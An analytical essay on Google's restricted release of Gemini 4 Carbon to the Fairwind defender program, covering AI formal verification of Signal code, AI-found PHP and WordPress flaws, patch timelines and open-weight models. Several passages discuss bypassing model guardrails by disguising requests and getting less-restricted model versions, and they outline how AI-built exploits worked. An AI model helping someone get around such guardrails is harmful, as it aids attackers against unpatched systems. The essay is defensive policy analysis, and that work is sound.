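On 28 October Google said it was still adjusting Carbon's guardrails, so customers had reason to expect an account of the changes. The press reports of the release, by Keverenge and Qureshi, cover products, prices and scores, but neither describes a change to the guardrails, a result from the restricted period or a finding by the government's testers. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page still had none of this at the end of November. Pogorelec had reported added safeguards on 29 October, so at least some of them predated the general release. It is unclear what Google added in the 13 days between its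 statement and the release.

The release-day cyber scores that Qureshi reports don't show what the public model will refuse, because Google measured them without guardrails. Google comes closest to describing the public rules when it says that Argon should refuse harmful requests and still help with legitimate dual-use research. If the same rule applies to Carbon, a programmer should have little trouble getting it to review and patch her own code, but its response to a request for a working exploit is much harder to predict.

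A security team can find out how much the public version's restrictions affect its work by giving it a few dozen of its own authorized tasks and counting the refusals. The team would be wise to do this before an attack, since it won't have time to apply for a different version during one.

### What AlphaProof Code proved about Signal

Four hours before the Carbon post, Google DeepMind published *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which introduced AlphaProof Code, a set of AI agents that prove properties of software. The agents had proved security guarantees for code from libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the messaging app Signal. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that the agents were built on Carbon.

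A proof covers every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs and can miss a flaw that none of them triggers. This happened with the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview later found.

To make such a proof, someone first describes mathematically what the program does, then writes a specification, an exact statement of the property they want. A specification for a messaging program might require that the program never accept a message altered in transit. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program, as described, always meets the specification.

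The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. Lean tracks what remains to be shown and accepts the proof when nothing is left. A finished proof must not contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets a writer skip a step. The agents could make any number of mistakes along the way, because Lean rejects any invalid step. This check is much stricter than the one CodeMender uses for its patches, which relies on tests and a language model's judgment.

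Kohli and Chaudhuri report more than three million lines of proof, reaching down to the machine instructions. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into the instructions that the processor runs. A proof about the instructions would catch a compiler error that broke the specification, which a proof about the source code would miss. Either kind of proof can also catch a programmer's mistake. One careless line of code could make Signal's protocol, the rules for exchanging keys and messages, fail even if its design is secure.

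EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million lines. The two counts may include different files, and length does not make a proof stronger. Lean checks all those lines, so a skeptic mainly needs to read the specification and the description of the program. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026) reports that DeepMind published the proof files on GitHub. Outsiders can therefore check this result far more easily than Google's reports of what Carbon did inside the company.

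### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only part of Signal. EconoTimes reports that the agents worked on a small compiled test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not on all of libsignal. The proof therefore excludes group chats and the app on people's phones. An attacker who controls the phone can read a message after Signal has decrypted it, however good the encryption is.

A proof about machine instructions also applies only to the program that contains them. A phone runs a different build of the code, and each update changes it. To keep the guarantee, somebody has to repeat the proof for every new version, or at least for the parts that changed. Agents could make this repetition practical, which may matter more than the first proof.

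The result also covers only the properties that the team specified, so a danger that nobody wrote down remains possible, as Newzroom dot Africa notes. For example, a specification that covers only a program's output leaves out its running time, which attackers can sometimes measure to work out a secret key. Proofs about encryption usually also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. In *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, Ganglani (2026) rightly warns against reading the Signal result as proof that the code has no bugs.

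An experiment from July shows that this is a practical problem. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption algorithms and a messaging client. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code, and supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects. This suggests that defenders should keep testing software after they have proved things about it. It doesn't suggest that Signal has similar defects, because the agent wrote its own software and used different tools.

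Even with these limits, proving that code lacks a flaw is an unusually good use of a model like Carbon, because it helps defenders much more than attackers. Such a proof gives an attacker almost nothing to use, whereas an exploit works for anyone who has it. A failed attempt could point to a real flaw, so defenders might want to keep failed attempts private until they have fixed the code.

General release let outsiders try similar work with the same underlying model. They would still need people who can write a good specification, and a rural hospital is unlikely to have any. The hospital would benefit most if the maintainers of its encryption library did the work for everyone.

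### Neon follows eight days later

On 18 November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Neon*, gives the same day as the release date, so customers apparently did not have to wait for Neon as they had for Carbon. Neon cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Carbon's December rates.

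On SEC-bench Pro, which tests skill at finding flaws, Google DeepMind reports 90.5% for Neon and 88.2% for Carbon. Neon thus missed about a fifth fewer flaws than the model that Google had kept from the public three weeks before. These results count against the view that Carbon's skill at finding flaws justified holding it back.

Google may have had good reasons to treat Carbon and Neon differently. By 18 November Carbon was already public, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had scored 88.3% on the same test, so Neon gave attackers only a little more help finding flaws. Google's safety framework allows this, since it takes account of what competing public models can do.

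Carbon's largest lead had been in exploitation, where it is hard to compare with Neon. Google DeepMind's table has no ExploitGym score for Neon and no WebExploitBench score for Carbon. On WebExploitBench, Neon scored 51.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%. If Neon is clearly worse than Carbon at writing exploits, releasing it at once was consistent with Google's caution in October. If it is as good, Google relied on its guardrails alone for a model about as dangerous as the one it had released in stages.

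Google also added Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday coding. By 3 December, a Google post reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* listed who could use each of the three models. The table also includes the specialist security models, as Google DeepMind described them in late November.

| Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, including people who pay nothing |
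| Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, paying developers, businesses |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers, businesses |
| "Gemini for cyber" models | Some Fairwind partners |

Carbon's terms had hardly changed since 10 November, and AI Pro subscribers still couldn't use it. The most likely reason is cost, since Carbon uses so many tokens. Security is a less likely reason, because the same subscribers could use Neon.

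### From earlier access to fewer refusals

Argon's first partners got both early access and a version with fewer refusals. Early access stops being an advantage at general release, but a version with fewer refusals can remain useful for as long as the public version has guardrails. Carbon's early access period ended on 10 November, and it is unclear whether partners have kept a version that refuses less.

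The clearest remaining difference was in access to Google's specialist models. In late November, Google DeepMind still offered some Fairwind partners exclusive access to its Gemini for cyber models. It didn't give a version number, but in September the specialist model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which had looser restrictions on security work.

Fairwind offered partners looser restrictions from its first day and added early access to the flagship models a month later. Once Argon and Carbon were public, looser restrictions were again the main advantage partners had over paying customers.

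Giving defenders a model early makes sense if the danger falls as they patch flaws and the developer finishes its guardrails, while giving them a less restricted version makes sense if the danger lasts. An attacker can use an exploit just as well in December as in October, so a developer worried about exploits has no obvious date on which to stop vetting people.

The change also makes exclusion from Fairwind a bigger disadvantage. A hospital outside the program that could afford Carbon got it less than two weeks after the first defenders. But if the hospital needs a model that will write an exploit to confirm a flaw, waiting may not help. It has to join Fairwind, find a similar program at another company, or do that part of the work by hand. Because the benefit now has no end date, Google's unexplained criteria, such as how it treats an applicant's past breaches, matter much more.

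Fairwind logins remain worth stealing after a general release. In early November a stolen login could have given a thief a model that nobody could buy, and in December it could still open a specialist model that refuses less than the public ones. Fairwind therefore needs hardware security keys and records of use for as long as the access lasts, not only during the two weeks when a flagship model is secret.

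How much Fairwind partners gain from the less restricted version depends on how well the public version's guardrails work. If outsiders can bypass them by disguising a request, the partners' version is mostly a convenience. If they can't, honest defenders in the program have a real advantage over those outside it. OpenAI has published how often its general and specialist models complete the same risky security requests. Similar figures from Google would show what Fairwind partners still get that Carbon subscribers don't.

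## How much a two-week head start helps defenders

Google DeepMind promises Fairwind partners "a critical head start against cyber threats". With Carbon, the head start lasted 13 days at most, and 11 if the first defenders got access on 30 October. The argument for giving it to them has four premises:

1. Defenders use the model in those days to find vulnerabilities they would otherwise have missed.
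2. Somebody writes patches that work.
3. The people who run the software install the patches before an attack.
4. Attackers have no equally good tool in the meantime.

If all four claims are true, attackers who later get the model will find that the easiest flaws are gone. Events in 2026 strongly support the claim about finding flaws, but give much less support to the claims about patching, installation and attackers' tools. A short head start can still help somewhat even if those three claims are false.

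### What Wiz found with Argon

The main example is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. When a request ran out of memory at certain points, PHP sometimes kept data it had only half set up and later used it as if it were complete. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. The PHP project released patches for both vulnerabilities on 21 October.

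Wiz was one of the finders. According to its own account, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the underlying flaws were very old, but exploiting them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Using frontier models, the team built working exploits for several applications in hours. It took control of test sites running WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for managing websites.

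Wiz found the flaws on 19 August with Argon's help and reported them to PHP on 24 August, according to KIberblick's *KI findet PHP-Lücke, BSI rät zum Abschalten* (2026), which cites Wiz. Google confirms that Argon played a part, but Betz and Popa (2026) write in *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* that Wiz used "a mix of models", so it is unclear how much of the credit Argon deserves.

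The case is weaker evidence for Fairwind than it first appears. Wiz belongs to Google and had Argon six weeks before any outside partner, so its discovery came from internal use, not the access program. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the security company Calif had already reported the flaws to PHP on 11 August, eight days before Wiz found them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* names the model Calif used as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release since 9 July. PHP would have learned of the danger even if Wiz had never used Argon, although Wiz's exploits and its help in checking the patch were useful.

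A 2024 security audit had already found one of the two flaws. PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking existing software or causing new problems, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack. Work stalled and restarted for months. Greig reports that the fix became the security team's top priority after the August findings made the danger clear.

Defenders can usually patch a flaw without an exploit, but a working exploit can persuade maintainers to accept an awkward patch. This persuasive use, which the benchmarks don't measure, is a good reason to give defenders a version of the model that refuses less, but a weaker reason to give it to them two weeks early.

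### From discovery to an installed patch

A WordPress vulnerability from July is a useful comparison because almost everything about its repair went quickly. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber Security News reports that the model took about four hours to turn an initial flaw into a complete takeover of a site. The discovery used about $25 worth of a $200 monthly subscription. Kues took much longer to understand the exploit than the model took to write it.

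WordPress released its patch on 17 July. If Kues used the model after its general release on 9 July, as the subscription suggests, at most eight days passed between discovery and patch.

| Interval | WordPress flaw | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to patch | Probably 8 days or less | 63 days from Wiz's discovery |
| Patch to installation | Forced automatic updates | Hours for some sites, perhaps never for about half of vulnerable systems |
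| Patch to attack | Mass attacks within 2 days | First known attempt 4 days before the patch |

Carbon's 13-day head start would have been long enough for the WordPress repair, but not for the PHP repair. Wiz had Argon 55 days before the public did, and the PHP patch still arrived eight days after Argon's general release. From 13 to 21 October, anyone with a paid account could use Argon, which had helped find two of the year's most serious flaws, while both flaws were still unpatched.

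The first known attack attempt came in those eight days. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates it to 17 October, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which detected it. Nothing connects the attempt to Argon. Many people who could have accidentally revealed something knew about the flaws by then, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been public for three months. But Google owned Wiz and could have known the flaws were unpatched when it released Argon, so in this case it relied on the public version's guardrails rather than the head start.

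Most repairs probably take longer than WordPress's and less time than PHP's. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw reported through Project Glasswing. If a hospital then took another two weeks to install the patch, which would be respectable for an organization that has to test updates first, the whole process would take 28 days.

If a defender finds the flaw on the first day of a 13-day head start, the hospital is exposed for 15 days after general release instead of 28, a reduction of nearly half. If the flaw takes 63 days to patch and the patch takes 14 days to install, the head start reduces the exposure by only about a sixth, from 77 days to 64. Both calculations favor Google's policy, because they assume that the defender finds the flaw immediately and that no attacker could have found it with another model before Carbon's general release.

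A head start helps even when repairs take longer than the head start, because all the later work happens sooner. But defenders can finish before the public gets the model only if the software's owner can patch quickly and push the update out automatically.

### Why installation is the weakest link

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day the patches were released working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. PHP also runs inside products that few people think of as websites, such as firewalls, routers and network storage. Updating WordPress did not help, because the flaws were in PHP itself.

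Greig cites an analysis by the security service VirusTotal, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, about 15%, showed a version that PHP no longer supports, and only 85,000 showed the newest version available before the emergency patches. These figures don't measure how many systems were vulnerable, since operating system suppliers often repair an old version without changing its number. Even a longer head start wouldn't help systems that are never patched, and Cisco's research group Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

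Some organizations disconnected their servers. KIberblick lists the Charité hospital in Berlin, the Berlin police's online reporting service, and government sites in Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands among those that went offline. This stops an attack but also prevents patients and citizens from using the service. Smaller measures gave only partial protection. Tsai quotes a PHP core developer, Gina Peter Banyard, who replied to one suggested workaround that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

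Attackers can also work out a flaw by comparing the patched code with the old version. Searchlight Cyber withheld the technical details of the WordPress flaw to give site owners time, but public exploit code appeared within hours and mass attacks followed on 19 July. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has warned that AI tools speed up this kind of analysis.

Early access has a clearer benefit when a bank uses the head start to repair its own internal software, because the fix reveals nothing to outsiders. When a partner patches software that thousands of others use, the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who will probably be able to exploit it before slow installers update. Those installers may be worse off for a while than if the flaw had stayed hidden, though that depends on how soon an attacker would have found it independently.

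Reports differ on how much damage the PHP attacks did. Arghire describes mass activity shortly after the patches, and KIberblick relays a report that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, saw millions of exploit attempts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a less alarming account. These accounts are compatible if most attempts failed. An attacker typically had to send thousands or tens of thousands of requests before the exploit worked reliably, and this difficulty may have protected people who were slow to install the patches more than any head start did.

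### A secret that too many people knew

People with early access to a model usually learn of particular flaws early, and they have to keep those flaws secret until the patch is ready. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes the PHP effort as in some ways exemplary, but says cooperation broke down "at the moment of truth".

PHP had planned to publish on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' official identification numbers appeared in forums and on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which people kept sharing after Calif deleted it. On the morning of 21 October, Chainguard, a supplier of secure software packages, gave its customers the fix before the official release. The PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the patch while everyone else waited for it. PHP brought its release forward by a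 day, but it couldn't publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

The program has more than 650 partners. Admitting more defenders spreads the benefit and addresses the complaint that the program is too exclusive, but each new participant raises the risk of a leak. Google can share the model widely while limiting who learns of each discovery. This would better protect the discoveries, but most partners would get no warning about flaws that others had found in software they use.

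### Organizations that never get an invitation

Restricted releases tend to leave out small organizations and volunteer maintainers, but supporters can reply that a single early user at a large platform can protect many outsiders. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) notes that WordPress turned on forced automatic updates because the flaw was so severe, so owners of small websites could get the patch without having heard of it. Before the PHP disclosure, companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly prepared defenses for customers who couldn't patch immediately.

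But protection doesn't always reach everyone at the same time. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, gave paying customers a firewall rule against the July flaw on the day of the patch. It planned to give free users the same rule 30 days later, on 16 August. Mass attacks began within two days of the patch, so a free user whose automatic update failed would have lacked the rule during four weeks of active attacks.

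The reply also works less well for volunteer maintainers, who are supposed to produce the fixes that reach everyone else. A week before the patches, Daubois (2026) described PHP's security workers in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asked businesses for money. Krazit reports that OpenAI's Patch the Planet program gave open-source projects access to models the company otherwise restricts. Inviting maintainers directly is better than waiting for help to reach them through others, but the PHP team was short of people who understood the core of the language. A model could much more easily show the team that the flaw was dangerous than choose which compatibility problem to accept.

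### What attackers could already use

Delaying Carbon's general release protects people only to the extent that Carbon can do things other available models can't. Carbon was only slightly better at finding flaws than GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, and Google's Neon overtook Carbon three weeks later.

Researchers found the flaws behind both web emergencies, in WordPress and PHP, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model weaker than Carbon. Calif worked within an OpenAI program and may have had a version that refused less than the public one. Kues seems to have used an ordinary subscription. A criminal with the same patience, $25 and a way around the guardrails might have found the WordPress flaw first. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that attackers later installed hidden control programs on vulnerable servers.

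So far, defenders seem to have found the most serious flaws first. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI discovered the PHP flaws before attackers did. That is a strong argument for getting good models to defenders quickly, but a weaker one for keeping them from everyone else, since the model OpenAI credits was already public.

The restriction mattered more for exploitation. Carbon's 12.4-point lead over Astra on ExploitGym would correspond to about 111 of the test's 898 tasks. If most of that lead reflects skill rather than Astra's refusals, an attacker with full access to Carbon could turn a noticeably larger share of known flaws into working attacks. The two-week delay gave defenders some time to install patches before that happened, but it was short compared with how long installation takes.

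Neon's skill at patching shows that a capable public model can help defenders as well as attackers. Neon scored 70.7% on the second version of CWE-bench, compared with 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A town council's programmer who had waited for Neon could pay for a very good patching model without having to apply for access.

Defenders face a different deadline from open-weight models, because users can remove their guardrails. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put these models six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds for Carbon, attackers will have an equivalent model without guardrails around May or June 2027.

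The 13-day restriction covers about a fifteenth of the time defenders have before that date. Even the PHP repair, which took 63 days, would fit well within six months. This strengthens the case for general release if the guardrails mostly hold, because every defender can then start work while attackers get a version that refuses to help them. If the guardrails fail easily, attackers get the full model on the first day and the six months help defenders very little. The gap may also differ for exploit-writing, where Carbon's lead over other closed models was unusually large.

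### Finding more than anyone can fix

Early access could also add to a backlog that defenders already can't clear. Searchlight Cyber argues that AI is adding "exponentially more vulnerabilities" to it and that many organizations' ability to fix them has not kept up. The company sells tools for managing this problem, so it has an interest in calling it severe, but PHP's experience is consistent with its account.

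Between 1 July and the October patches, PHP published 15 vulnerabilities and received more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and writes every patch. The bad reports take time from the few people who have to fix the real flaws.

The work continued after the emergency. Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch fixed the root cause and removed every variant. Two days after the patch was released, somebody publicly disclosed another critical PHP flaw. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the PHP project was preparing a fix for 19 November. By then, attackers had known about the flaw for 27 days, about twice as long as Carbon's restricted period.

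PHP patched seven critical vulnerabilities that day, and one of the problems was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described how attackers could return to the same line of attack if something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a user's session data. A patch written under pressure may not be the last one, so a full repair can take even longer than the 63 days.

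OpenAI expects discoveries of this kind to increase sharply in the coming months. It has proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, in which maintainers decide who learns about each flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). KIberblick points out that the plan comes from a company whose models find these flaws. The plan is still sensible, because maintainers know best how many reports they can handle and which companies need the patch before it becomes public.

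Google could similarly ask Fairwind partners to send maintainers a tested patch with each report, and to hold back minor findings while a serious one is open. CodeMender already writes and tests patches, which should make them easier to supply. The PHP flaws would still have needed weeks of human judgment, but the maintainers might have had fewer other reports to read in the meantime.
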